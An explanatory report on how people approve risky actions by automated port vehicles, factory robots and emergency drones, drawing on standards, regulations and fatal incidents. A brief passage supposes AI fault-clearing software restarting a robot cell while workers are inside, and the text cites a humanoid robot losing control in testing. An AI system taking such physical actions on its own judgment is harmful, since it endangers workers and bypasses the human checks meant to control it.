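A second person may also follow the technician through the open gate without taking a key. A turnstile and a rule that nobody enters on someone else's key both help prevent this. Konecranes, which makes port cranes and carriers, says marking and enforcing restricted areas is particularly important at shift handovers and in bad weather. At a handover, the outgoing controller should name everyone inside, and the new controller should call each of them by radio.

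Closing a block delays containers, which tempts people to ask for "just two minutes" without a closure. Grouping visits removes much of that temptation because the block is closed for less time overall. If clearing and restarting the block take ten minutes each time, three separate 15-minute visits close it for 75 minutes, but a single visit by all three technicians closes it for 25.

### Clearing a truck that has stopped

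Suppose a truck stops because of a dark shape on the road ahead. The shape could be a plastic sheet, a dropped lashing rod or a crouching person. The truck keeps its brakes on and sends the controller a request.

The controller checks the truck's pictures and the view from a fixed camera at a different angle, and radios anyone working nearby. The controller should approve the request only after positively identifying the object; failing to see a person in the picture is not enough. In a hypothetical port where 100 trucks each make one such stop a day, the trucks send 36,500 requests a year. If one in 1,000 involves a person and the controller misses 5% of those, the controller sends a truck towards someone about twice a year, and only the scanner can prevent an accident.

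If there is room to pass, the controller can approve a slow detour with the scanner on. If the object blocks the road, someone has to remove it. Driving over it would mean switching off the scanner's protection, which no approver should be able to do.

Sending someone to pick up the sheet creates a new danger. Designers usually make a truck set off again once its path is clear, and removing the sheet clears the path while the worker may be standing beside a wheel. Before anyone approaches, the controller has to change the truck's state from "waiting" to "locked". Only the worker should be able to release that lock, by using a key switch on the truck and then stepping away. The controller then approves the restart after checking both sides of the truck, because in mixed traffic an impatient lorry driver may have started to overtake.

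A machine stopped by a fault needs the same lock. Splash247's *Scottish port operator fined over crane death* reports that Craig Logan, a 22-year-old engineer, died at a Scottish coal terminal while checking a fault that had halted a crane. The operator, Clydeport, admitted failing to assess the risks and ensure a safe system of work, and was fined £300,000. Approval from a control room would have made little difference unless the control room had also locked the crane.

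Someone also has to review the stops together. In 2018 a manually driven straddle carrier tipped over during a U-turn at Auckland's port and killed its driver. According to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Ports of Auckland sentenced following 2018 fatality*, the port had been receiving alarmingly high numbers of tip alarms, which sound when a carrier corners too fast, and had not introduced safe procedures in response. Controllers who clear stopped trucks one by one could miss a similar pattern. If trucks stop at the same junction 30 times a week, an engineer should find out why.

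### A crane lift outside normal limits

A remote crane driver can make ordinary lifts under a standing authorisation that sets limits for weight, wind and container type. A lift outside those limits needs approval.

In another invented example, a crane lifts two containers side by side. The ship's list gives their weights as 12 and 14 tonnes, but when the cables tighten, the load sensor reads 38 tonnes. The control system stops the hoist after 20 centimetres. The list may be wrong, or a third container may still be attached underneath.

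The shift supervisor should decide, because the driver is under pressure to keep lifting. The supervisor looks at close-up pictures of the containers' corners, checks the wind, and asks the lashing foreman on deck whether anyone is in the bay or the walkways beside it. During these checks, the hoist brake holds the load, and a height limit in the crane's hardware prevents the driver from raising it further. The overload cut-off stays active whatever the supervisor decides. The safe state is the load back on the stack, lowered only after the foreman has confirmed that nobody is reaching underneath. In this case the supervisor should refuse the lift and have the lashers release the third container.

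An accident of this kind, involving a crane that was not automated, killed a lasher, Pala'amo Kalati, at Auckland at 2 am on 30 August 2020. According to *Maritime New Zealand v Port of Auckland Limited* (New Zealand District Court, 2023), the crane was lifting pairs of containers off a ship when it accidentally lifted a third from below. The third container came loose and fell on Kalati in the walkway beside the bay. *Port of Auckland Sentenced Over Port Worker's Death* (Schuler, 2023) reports that the port pleaded guilty to two charges and was fined NZ$500,000.

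Approval before the lift would probably have changed nothing, because the plan was a routine lift of two containers. Checking the weight once the crane had taken the load might have revealed the third container, but not reliably. An empty 20-foot container weighs a little over two tonnes, and if a port accepts a 5% difference between listed and measured weight, a 40-tonne lift can be two tonnes too heavy before the check stops it. A rule against lifting while anyone is in the bay or a neighbouring walkway would have protected Kalati whatever the third container weighed.

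Supervisors can also start to do the weight check out of habit. If wrong paperwork causes 49 out of 50 alerts (an invented figure), they will start to assume that the paperwork is wrong every time. Weighing containers when they arrive at the port would remove most of these alerts.

### Auckland's automated straddle carriers

The Port of Auckland decided in 2016 to automate its yard while it kept working, and bought 27 automated straddle carriers. They began regular work in 2020. That November, one failed to make a turn, went over a concrete barrier and hit a container. A port spokesman told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that this was "sort of within the parameters of what we might expect" (*Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback*). The port took all 27 out of operation while it investigated.

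According to the Maritime Union of New Zealand (2021), an automated carrier put a 40-foot refrigerated container on top of a 20-foot one in February 2021. The weight of the refrigeration motor kept the stack balanced for a while, but it later tipped. In March, according to Haworth and Smith, the council's safety review found that the project was "unable to make a robust safety case" for the carriers. At about 3 am on 17 June, a software fault made a carrier hit a stacked container with the one it was carrying. According to Port Technology's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations*, the company said that the geofence had kept everyone out of danger but that a repeat might put people at risk. The company suspended automated operations.

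Ports of Auckland ended its terminal automation project in June 2022 and wrote off about NZ$65 million, mainly for software and guidance systems. According to DCN, a shipping news outlet, two independent assessments had found that finishing the project would need significant further investment. Mark Binns, an infrastructure expert, then reviewed the failure. The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022) reports that Binns considered the failure to analyse software risks the most significant weakness in the business case. Haworth and Smith quote the review's finding that someone had changed vital acceptance tests to make them easier to pass, for reasons Binns could not establish. The former chair and chief executive reject the review and say the project could have succeeded without COVID and the workers' attitude.

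Requiring a person to approve each movement would probably not have prevented either collision. The published accounts suggest that the carriers failed to carry out ordinary movements correctly, so an approver would have seen a reasonable plan and allowed it. The geofence and automatic protection against leaving the planned path were the right defences. A person might have noticed the badly planned stack, but a rule against putting a 40-foot container on a single 20-foot one costs less and does not depend on anyone staying alert.

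The approval that could have mattered was the decision to put the fleet back to work after each fault. The port had already taken the carriers offline for an urgent software fix earlier in November 2020, weeks before one crossed the barrier. Someone outside the project team should have had to approve each return to service, using acceptance tests that the team could not change. (The maker's certification of a terminal vehicle is a separate matter, and it cannot cover every later software change at the port.)

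### Who should approve

Dock unions want a say in automation partly because their members have knowledge that the software lacks. Grant Williams, a stevedore who worked on Auckland's automated carriers, told Haworth and Smith, "Many a time I've heard a sound and stopped." Williams added that an automated carrier would have kept going until its sensors triggered a stop. The union said managers briefed it twice on a decision they had already made. Binns, who was not working for the union, also found that the project team had too few trusted senior experts from within the business.

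Operators want to move more containers without extending the port into the harbour, and automation can take people away from heavy machines. Haworth and Smith acknowledge that automated machines caused none of the three worker deaths at Auckland during the project, but they blame managers for putting the project ahead of safety. *Automation is now an option for all ports*, by the port insurer TT Club, adds that remote jobs are open to people once excluded by the physical demands of dock work.

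The unions' argument is strong where a decision depends on being on site. A lashing foreman who says that the walkway is not clear, or a technician who has not returned a key, should be able to stop the action, and the control room should not be able to overrule them. The argument is much weaker for routine moves inside an empty fenced yard, where an approver would have nothing to add. A terminal operator can recruit control room staff who have worked on the quay, which gives both sides some of what they want. The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* recommends that employers and workers discuss such changes together. These discussions also have a practical safety purpose, because an approver depends on people in the yard to report near misses. CHASNZ found that the poor relationship between the port and the union at Auckland had at times held back safety improvements.

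### Ships without crews

Ships arriving at the quay may also be autonomous. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code covers remote operations centres, where people ashore operate some or all of a ship's functions. A centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, and adding a second ship may mean reviewing the original approval.

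One human master is responsible for the ship at any time. The master may work ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Only one location can control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the control centre must show which one it is. If the centre fails, the ship must not be left in an unsafe state.

Under the code, the navigation system may not use a new or changed voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. The code does not require the master to approve each turn to avoid a collision, which is sensible because the ship might have to turn before the master could answer. The master must still be able to override the system immediately, by means that do not depend on the system.

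Two provisions matter particularly to port workers. Nobody should be able to start machinery remotely while an authorised person on board is servicing it, a rule with the same purpose as the technician's key in block C. During mooring, remote operators must also have enough information and control to take account of the people involved. The centre has to keep its data in tamper-proof storage, and the code requires it to keep logs for at least 30 days.

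The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the next step is a working group in December 2026 to plan how to learn from the code's use. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, a port should ask the operator of an arriving autonomous ship who its master is, where it is controlled from, and how to lock the propulsion while people handle the mooring lines.

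## Approving robot work in a factory

Factories had approval controls for dangerous machines long before AI. A technician who turns a mode key, holds down a switch or hangs a padlock on a circuit breaker is deciding whether a robot may move while someone is within reach. A factory that adds an AI planner should keep all of these controls. They protect people better than they document decisions, since many record that a robot stopped or started but not who decided that it should.

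The two most important international standards here are ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, and ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, including mobile robots. ISO (2025) revised both parts of ISO 10218. The second part covers the finished robot cell, meaning the robot, its tools, its workpieces and the guards around them. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, and the 2025 edition requires more than 20.

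### The gates that factories already have

A robot's **operating mode** determines how it may start moving. In automatic mode it runs its program at full speed, normally with nobody inside the guards. In manual reduced-speed mode a person can stand next to it and move it step by step, for example to teach it a new path. A manual high-speed mode lets a technician check a program at closer to its working speed. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, from the American standards body ANSI, explains that the mode selector should lock in each position, for example with a removable key, and that access codes can replace it. If a technician takes the key into the cell, nobody outside can easily switch the robot back to automatic. A personal code also identifies who changed the mode.

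An **enabling switch** is a hand-held, three-position switch that allows the robot to move only while someone holds it in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. In reduced-speed mode the usual limit is 250 millimetres per second, so if the person takes half a second to react, the robot travels about 12 centimetres before it begins to stop. At 2 metres per second it would travel a metre. The switch gives the approver more control than most forms of approval, because the approver is watching the robot and can withdraw approval by relaxing a hand. But it protects only the person holding it, so anyone else in the cell needs their own switch.

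Opening an **interlocked guard** stops the robot. A heavy arm takes time to stop, so some gates stay locked until the arm is still. Closing the gate must not restart the robot, because someone may still be inside. A restart needs a separate reset. ISO treats restart interlocks, resets and the prevention of trapping as separate subjects.

**Lockout** cuts off a machine's energy and keeps it off with a padlock. The US rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, is OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, from the federal workplace safety regulator. The worker identifies the energy sources, shuts the machine down, isolates each source, locks each isolating device, releases any stored energy and checks that the machine is dead. On a robot, stored energy includes compressed air in the gripper and the weight of a raised arm. Each member of a crew fixes a personal lock, and normally only the person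 who fixed a lock may remove it. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), which introduced the rule, estimated that it would prevent about 122 deaths a year. (It does not cover marine terminals, which have their own regulations.)

Under OSHA's lockout rule, push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not count as isolating devices, so neither a mode key nor a "locked" status in fleet software can replace lockout. Tags, unlike locks, only warn people, and OSHA says they "may evoke a false sense of security". The same is true of a "do not start" flag on a screen.

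A **permit to work** suits jobs whose dangers extend beyond one machine, such as welding near a solvent store. It lists the job, the place, the people, the precautions and the expiry time. The person in charge of the area signs it before the job starts, and the worker signs it off at the end. A method statement, which ISO (2023) defines in the final draft of ISO 3691-4, describes how to do a task safely. It can stay in use for years, whereas a permit allows one job at one time.

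| Mechanism | What it usually leaves on record |
| --- | --- |
| Mode selector | The time of each change, and the person's identity if they used a personal code |
| Enabling switch | At most, when someone pressed and released it |
| Interlocked guard | When the gate opened and closed, but not who went in or whether they came out |
| Lockout | A name on the lock while it is in place, and often nothing afterwards |
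| Permit to work | A signed document with names, times and precautions |

OSHA's lockout rule requires written procedures, training certificates with names and dates, and an inspection at least once a year. The inspection certificate must identify the machine, the date, the employees and the inspector. But the rule does not require a record of each lockout, so a factory could comply fully and still be unable to show who had locked out a robot on a given day. A logbook or a scanner beside the lock cabinet could record this cheaply.

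### Entering a robot cell and restarting it

In this invented example, a welding robot stops because a sensor has failed to detect a bracket. If a technician can clean the sensor through a hatch without reaching the robot, nobody needs to enter. If the job is to correct a position the robot has learned, the robot needs power, so the technician uses reduced-speed mode and an enabling switch. Here the sensor is behind the robot and covered in weld spatter, so the technician has to go in and clean it:

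1. The technician stops the robot with its normal stop. IBF Solutions explains that the 2025 edition added this function partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, and that it should not make the robot drop its load.
2. The shift leader approves the entry after checking whether a neighbouring robot or conveyor can reach into the cell, and has that isolated too if it can.
3. The technician isolates the electricity and the air, locks both, vents the air and presses "start" to confirm that nothing moves.
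4. After cleaning the sensor, the technician takes out the tools, checks that everyone has left, removes the locks and tells the people nearby.
5. The technician presses a reset button at the back of the cell, where the view from outside is worst, then walks out, closes the gate and presses a second button within 20 seconds.
6. The shift leader, standing at the cell, approves the restart.

The two buttons in step 5 force someone to walk through the blind spot just before the restart. The 20-second limit should be barely long enough for the walk, because a longer limit gives someone else time to enter unnoticed.

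Testing the sensor complicates lockout because the test needs power. OSHA allows a worker to remove the locks for a test only after clearing away tools and people, and the worker must isolate and lock the machine again before continuing work. If the first cleaning didn't work, it is tempting to go back in briefly without the locks.

Suppose the sensor fails ten times a shift, cleaning takes a minute, and locking out and restarting takes eight. The lockout procedure then takes up 80 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and someone will eventually skip it. The rule has an exception for minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and integral to production, provided that other measures protect the worker effectively. A factory might be able to use this exception here, but it would be better to move the sensor so that people can clean it from outside.

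### A fatal restart in Alabama

In June 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, who was 20, and three colleagues entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. Federal investigators found that the company had let employees enter the station without shutting it down and securing its energy sources, had failed to provide locks for isolating it, and had poor machine guarding. The government proposed penalties of over $2.5 million against Ajin and two staffing agencies. In 2020, Ajin pleaded guilty to causing her death by wilfully violating the lockout rule.

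The isolation step failed before anyone touched the sensor. A robot waiting for a signal stands as still as one without power, and clearing a sensor fault can supply that signal. Pressing "start" from outside, as in step 3 above, is meant to reveal any remaining power while everyone is still safe.

An approval screen alone would not have helped much. It would have recorded which supervisor approved "enter station to clear fault", but the robot would still have been energised. Requiring a personal key from each of the four workers before a restart could have prevented the death, but the company had not provided padlocks and might not have provided keys either. The finding about missing locks also makes it hard to blame the workers for failing to follow the procedure.

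### Changing a program or a learned behaviour

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 puts more emphasis on the "robot application", which ISO defines to include the workpieces and the task program. A new program therefore changes the thing whose risks the factory assessed, even if nobody moves a bolt. (The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) can also treat a digital change as a "substantial modification".)

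Suppose a supplier offers an update to the AI model that picks castings out of a bin, and says the new version works 8% faster. The approver should be a process engineer who knows the robot cell and did not work on the update. The request needs to identify the old and new versions, what should change, which limits stay the same, and how to restore the old version. In their December 2025 guidance on industrial AI, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies recommend testing first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. Here, the production stage could start at reduced speed with an enabling switch, then continue in automatic mode with nobody inside the cell.

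For an ordinary program, the engineer can compare the two versions and see, for example, that one point has moved by 30 millimetres. The engineer can learn almost nothing from the changed numbers inside a neural network, and so has to judge the model by its behaviour, which takes many trials. In an invented example, the cell makes 5,000 picks a day, and 300 trial picks produce nothing dangerous. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of dangerous picks could still be as high as 1%, or 50 a day. To support a rate of one in 10,000, the engineer would need 30,000 trials with no dangerous picks, or six days of production, and would have to start again after the next update.

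Approval therefore has to rest mainly on limits the model cannot change, such as the speed, reach and force the safety controller allows. Force matters particularly when people work next to the robot. Yang and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoid robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Their survey also describes a Unitree humanoid that lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment, which is a good reason to keep people out of reach during trials.

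A factory should approve models and safety limits separately. The process engineer can approve a new model inside the existing limits. Raising a limit requires a new risk assessment and approval from the person responsible for the machine's safety. If one button installs both, an engineer installing a faster picking model may also install a higher speed limit that nobody examined.

A standing authorisation can cover small changes to ordinary programs, such as moving a taught point by up to 5 millimetres at the same speed. The software should measure the 5 millimetres from the point's position in the last fully approved version. Otherwise, ten permitted changes could move the point by 50 millimetres.

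If a model keeps learning during production, it is unclear which version anyone approved. The simplest solution is to freeze the model, collect data while it works, and approve each retrained version like any other update. The site also needs control over when updates arrive. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to get contracts that require suppliers to explain the AI in their products and let operators switch AI features off. They also want suppliers to warn operators about signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately.

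The same guidance warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, so freezing the model isn't enough. New lamps or shinier castings could alter the images the picking model receives, so its approval should list the test conditions and lapse when they change. The log should record these changes beside the software versions.

### Carrying a hazardous load through a shared aisle

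Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) notes that the standard for driverless trucks applies to operators as well as manufacturers and sets performance levels for functions such as braking and detecting people. The brakes must act when the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering. According to ANSI, they should also be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people.

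Preparing the route matters as much as the truck. ISO's final draft has an annex of requirements for route preparation and distinguishes several kinds of zone. A confined zone is an enclosed space meant to keep everyone out, and a restricted zone is meant to keep out unauthorised people. An operating hazard zone is a place where the truck could endanger someone, such as an area with low clearance or the spot where it picks up a load.

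The standard does not cover the extra hazards of explosive atmospheres or of loads such as acids and molten metal. ISO 10218-2 also excludes dangerous loads and the mobility of a robot arm on a moving platform. A certificate for the robot therefore does not show that it can carry acid safely, so the factory has to assess that itself.

In an invented example, a mobile robot has to carry a 25-litre drum of acid 80 metres to a plating line, through an aisle where people walk. With an ordinary load it travels at 1.2 metres per second and, like the warehouse robot described earlier, needs 0.95 metres to stop. Hard braking could tip the drum, so the engineer limits routine braking to 0.5 metres per second squared:

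| Speed | Travel before braking | Gentle braking | Margin | Total | Time for 80 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.30 m | 1.44 m | 0.20 m | 1.94 m | 67 s |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.36 m | 0.20 m | 0.71 m | 133 s |

Halving the speed more than makes up for the gentler braking and adds about a minute. The drum must still withstand an emergency stop, because the brakes will act at full force if the power fails. The engineer can test this with a drum of water.

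Two people should approve the trip. The worker who loads the drum confirms that the lid is sealed and the straps are tight. The area supervisor closes the barriers at both ends of the aisle, checks that it is empty and makes sure someone trained to deal with spills is on duty. The gate then releases one trip, at 0.6 metres per second, and the barriers stay closed until the robot arrives.

Stopping with the brakes on may not be a safe state for this load, because the robot could block an escape route or the load could leak where people have to pass. The factory can mark waiting bays every 20 metres and fit them with spill trays. If the fire alarm sounds, the robot continues to the next bay unless its scanner detects something in the way. Reaching the bay takes at most about 33 seconds. The factory should check this rule against its evacuation plan.

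Restarting after a stop also needs more care when the truck is carrying acid. ISO defines automatic restart as the truck resuming without outside input once whatever stopped it has cleared. That may be acceptable in some places for a box of screws. But if the load is acid, a person may have stepped in front of the truck because a drum was leaking, so the supervisor should look at the drum before letting the truck continue.

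If the factory makes the trip several times a day, it could schedule deliveries for breaks, when the aisle is closed anyway, and use a standing authorisation tied to the barriers. If there is space, a separate fenced route would remove most of the need for approval.

### When an AI model plans the task

Engineers normally finish programming a robot before its risk assessment is complete. But when an AI model turns an instruction such as "clear the bench" into a sequence of movements, the task program does not exist until someone gives the instruction. The bench may hold a coffee cup, a knife or a casting still hot from the furnace. Assessing every new plan from scratch would make the robot impractical to use.

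A workable compromise is a standing authorisation that fixes which objects the robot may pick up, with which tool, in what space, and up to what speed and force. The list of objects is the weak part, because it only works if each object is identified correctly. Yang and colleagues point out that an early error in such a system can carry through to later stages and cause physical harm. If the model mistakes a hot casting for a cold one, its plan will look acceptable. A temperature sensor that the planner does not control would catch this mistake.

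Remote restart has also become more tempting, since a technician who supports ten factories from one office can diagnose a fault in minutes and would like to reset the robot from there. IDEC, which makes industrial switches, lists local control, remote control and single point of control among the new sections of ISO 10218-2. Single point of control means that only one control station at a time can start the robot. Someone entering the cell should be able to switch the robot to local control without anyone elsewhere being able to reverse it.

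Cameras don't fully replace a person at the gate. They may not show a technician lying behind a fixture, and a frozen picture of an empty cell can look live. A remote technician can propose the restart, but a person at the cell should complete it with the reset buttons. If nobody is on site at night, the cell should stay stopped after any entry until someone arrives. This can cost the factory a night's production, but it can limit these losses by putting the parts that fail most often outside the guards.

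The same rule should apply to AI software that clears faults by itself. Such software could detect that the sensor is working again, treat the fault as over and resume the program while four people are inside. It can recommend a restart, but it should have no connection to the reset.

### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

The December 2025 guidance covers operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because it can be unreliable and invent plausible but false information. They also recommend limiting how far AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop.

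The design of a robot cell determines whether the robot's planner makes safety decisions. Choosing which casting to pick next is a production decision if separate hardware limits the robot's speed and stops it when people are near. Deciding that the cell is empty is a safety decision, and the planner should not make it. A factory can test its design by asking whether anyone could be hurt if the planner gave the worst possible answer. If so, the planner has a safety role, even if the supplier describes it differently.

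The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC treats AI that only makes recommendations differently from AI that controls equipment. Recommendations can go through the factory's existing procedure for approving changes. When AI controls equipment, they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds, independent sensors or changes in the machine's state to trigger human involvement. This is more realistic than asking someone to watch every movement, and it fits the gates described here, which apply when a robot changes mode, restarts or receives a new model.

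This advice is voluntary and quite general. Its main worked examples concern predictive maintenance, a much easier problem than a robot that plans its own movements. One of them uses read-only access to the equipment's data. The advice places LLMs mostly in business networks, away from the machines. The agencies note that current international AI standards mainly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial sites require. A factory that puts an LLM-based planner in a robot cell therefore can't cite this document as evidence that the design is safe.

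The advice on failure may be the most useful part for daily operation. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to set thresholds at which a system falls back to conventional automation or manual control. They also warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to work without it. For example, a factory could set a threshold of three failed picks in 100 and switch to the old fixed program when the model exceeds it. It should also run that program for one shift a month, because otherwise the program may be out of date for the current castings when it is needed.

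## Approving drones and robots in emergency response

A person may die while a fire service dispatcher looks for someone to approve a drone flight, whereas a factory can leave a robot cell stopped overnight and lose only a night's production. The approver also has less information than a yard controller. Nobody has mapped the scene, the caller may have given the wrong address, and police, fire and ambulance crews arrive with separate chains of command.

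A disaster may also cut off the network that carries the approval. Hurricane Helene washed away roads and severed communications in western North Carolina in September 2024. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, responders used drones to find survivors and passable roads. But US rules that require operators to keep their drones in sight hampered many of the longer flights that would have helped most.

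### Incident command and standing authorisations

Fire services had to coordinate urgent decisions among several agencies long before they had drones. US emergency services share an incident command system, in which one incident commander runs the response. When several agencies have legal responsibility, their commanders instead form a unified command and agree on one plan. Each supervisor normally directs three to seven people, and each plan covers a set period, often 12 hours.

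A standing authorisation fits easily into that plan because the plan already has an owner, a map and an end time. In a hypothetical flood, a commander might write that drone 2 may search the east bank between the two bridges, below 60 metres, until 18:00, and must land when a rescue helicopter calls in. The drone then needs no approval for each turn, and every agency can read what the drone is allowed to do. The authorisation should lapse when command passes to someone else, unless the new commander confirms it, so that the drone does not keep flying on the orders of someone who is no longer in charge.

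In the first minutes of an emergency there may be no incident commander, so the police or fire chief has to issue some authorisations in advance. Only the aviation authority, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can open the airspace. Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations* describes a tactical waiver that lets first responders fly drones beyond visual line of sight in extreme emergencies, within 1,500 feet of the pilot and under a height limit. An agency can get one only if it already operates under a certificate or waiver, so it has to do most of the paperwork before the emergency.

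The approvals might divide like this:

| Proposed action | Who approves it | Limits | If contact fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch to an emergency call | The duty pilot, under the chief's standing authorisation | Listed call types, area, height and weather | Return by a stored route or land at a preset spot |
| Fly near crewed aircraft at a wildfire | The air supervisor, on the incident commander's behalf | One block of airspace for one period | Land inside the block |
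| Drop water | The air supervisor, after ground crews confirm they are clear | One target, one drop | Keep the load |
| Use force against a person | A named senior officer, each time | One person, one use | Do nothing |

### Launching a drone to an emergency call

In a "drone as first responder" programme, a police or fire department keeps drones in docks around the city and sends one when a call comes in. Hundreds of US police departments have cleared a regulatory hurdle to starting one, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). In Sterling Heights, Michigan, the drones can take off in as little as 20 seconds, as FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026) reports. Tucson expects its drones to arrive within two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz.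 city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026).

At those speeds, the 41 seconds the yard controller took would triple the time to launch and lengthen the time to arrival by roughly a quarter to a third. Splitting the decision is better. Taking off and flying towards the call at a safe height is easy to reverse, so the chief's standing authorisation can cover it. Descending over the scene needs the pilot's approval. The pilot has the whole flight to read the call notes and question the dispatcher, so approval causes a delay only if the pilot has not decided by the time the drone arrives. If the call turns out to be a false alarm, the drone turns round.

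The chief can authorise only flights that the FAA's authorisation allows. The FAA's *Public Aircraft Public Safety Operation CoW COA FAQ* calls drone as first responder "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations", so starting a programme gives a department no new right to fly. Unmanned Aerial Online's *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires, Section by Section* (2026) describes two tiers in the current fast waiver process. A drone may fly at up to 200 feet if it stays "shielded", meaning close to buildings or other obstacles, where crewed aircraft rarely go. It may fly at up to 400 feet with equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft.

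A waiver can require safety equipment in place of a human observer. In December 2024, the police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received the first waiver of a type that let them fly drones without a visual observer, someone who watches the sky for other aircraft. Police1 reports that, depending on the drone's weight, such a waiver requires propeller guards or a parachute, anti-collision lights, and a receiver for the position signals that many crewed aircraft broadcast.

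A pilot also has to be on duty. Fort Worth has a team of ten for two drones, according to GovTech's *Drone Program Gives Fort Worth Police ‘Eyes in the Sky’* (2026). Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people before holidays and illness, so ten people can cover about two desks.

If the link fails on the way, the drone should turn back or land at a spot the department has chosen beforehand. If it carried on to the scene, the pilot couldn't move it out of the way of an air ambulance. The emergency itself may overload the mobile network, so a second link that doesn't use the same network is worth paying for.

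Chula Vista, California, started the first of these US programmes in 2018. A trained operator at police headquarters listens to incoming calls and decides whether to send a drone, and the department publishes the time, path and reason for each flight. Journalists at *WIRED* analysed about 10,000 of these records, covering July 2021 to September 2023, and found that roughly one flight in ten had no stated purpose and did not match any emergency call. All of those flights may have had proper reasons that were never written down, but outsiders cannot check. Software that blocked launches without an incident number or a written reason would have prevented most of these omissions.

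A department that publishes its drones' flight paths still has to decide who may see the video. A local newspaper publisher asked Chula Vista for a month of drone footage, and the city refused, treating all of it as investigation records. In 2023 a California appeal court ruled that the city couldn't withhold all the footage on that basis. Footage of a possible crime could stay private, but the city might have to release other footage, such as video of a stranded motorist. A department should therefore record the purpose of each flight at the time, because sorting thousands of videos afterwards is slow and expensive.

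### Flying near crewed aircraft at a wildfire

On 9 January 2025, a man launched a small DJI drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades fire. The FAA had closed the airspace to such flights. According to the US Justice Department, he flew the drone more than 2.5 kilometres and lost sight of it. It hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aeroplane with two people on board, and tore a hole about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing. The crew landed safely, but the aeroplane was out of service for several days and the repair cost at least $65,169. The man pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft.

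An approval gate at the fire service could not have stopped the pilot, because he never asked anyone for approval. His lawyer said that he had relied on the drone's geofence and that it had failed. In the same month, DJI replaced its automatic no-fly blocks in the United States with warnings that a user can dismiss. A fire service therefore has to detect intruding drones itself. The case also shows how little a pilot knows about the surrounding air once the drone is out of sight, which is why somebody other than the pilot should approve the fire service's own drone flights.

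At a large US wildfire, drone flights are approved by the air supervisor, who usually circles above the fire and clears aircraft in and out. The supervisor, unlike the drone's pilot, knows which aircraft are about to arrive. The approval should name a block of airspace, a start and end time, and a radio channel. A height limit alone gives poor protection, because aircraft come down to within about 60 metres of the ground to drop water. Keeping the drone on the far side of a ridge, or flying it only between drops, is safer.

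The air supervisor must also be able to cancel the approval early enough for the drone to land before an aeroplane arrives. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pilot takes 10 seconds to react and the drone then descends from 100 metres at 3 metres per second, which takes another 33 seconds. In those 43 seconds, an aeroplane flying at 57 metres per second (about 110 knots) covers nearly 2.5 kilometres, so the order to land has to go out before the aeroplane is that close.

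Many small drones respond to a lost link by climbing to a preset height and flying straight home. Over a city this avoids buildings, but at a wildfire it could send the drone through the path of a water bomber. The pilot should change this setting before take-off so that the drone lands inside its block, even if the drone burns. If the link is lost, the pilot warns the air supervisor, who keeps aircraft out of the block until the drone's battery must have run out. If only the voice radio fails, the pilot still controls the drone but should land it, because the air supervisor can no longer cancel the approval.

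### Dropping, spraying and using force

Water or fire retardant dropped from an aircraft can kill the people it is meant to help. In August 2018, a Boeing 747 dropped retardant on a fire in northern California and brought down a tree, which killed the firefighter Matthew Burchett. Several trained people had agreed to the drop, but investigators from Cal Fire, the state's fire service, found that it was far too low because the pilots and the crew guiding them had not noticed a hill on the flight path. Aircraft software with a terrain map could block such a low release without human approval. The approver's job is to check what the map cannot show, above all whether the crews on the ground have moved away.

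Trials have begun to automate water drops. In 2024, the helicopter maker Sikorsky and the Californian company Rain showed officials a Black Hawk that took off on command, found a small test fire and dropped water on it, with safety pilots on board. A person who starts such a mission approves its purpose, while the software calculates where and when to release the water. That is reasonable over an empty test site, but at a real fire the release should be a separate proposed action that the air supervisor approves after hearing from the ground crews. If contact fails before approval, the aircraft should keep its load. If the aircraft becomes too heavy to fly safely, it should release the water over an area that the commander has marked as empty.

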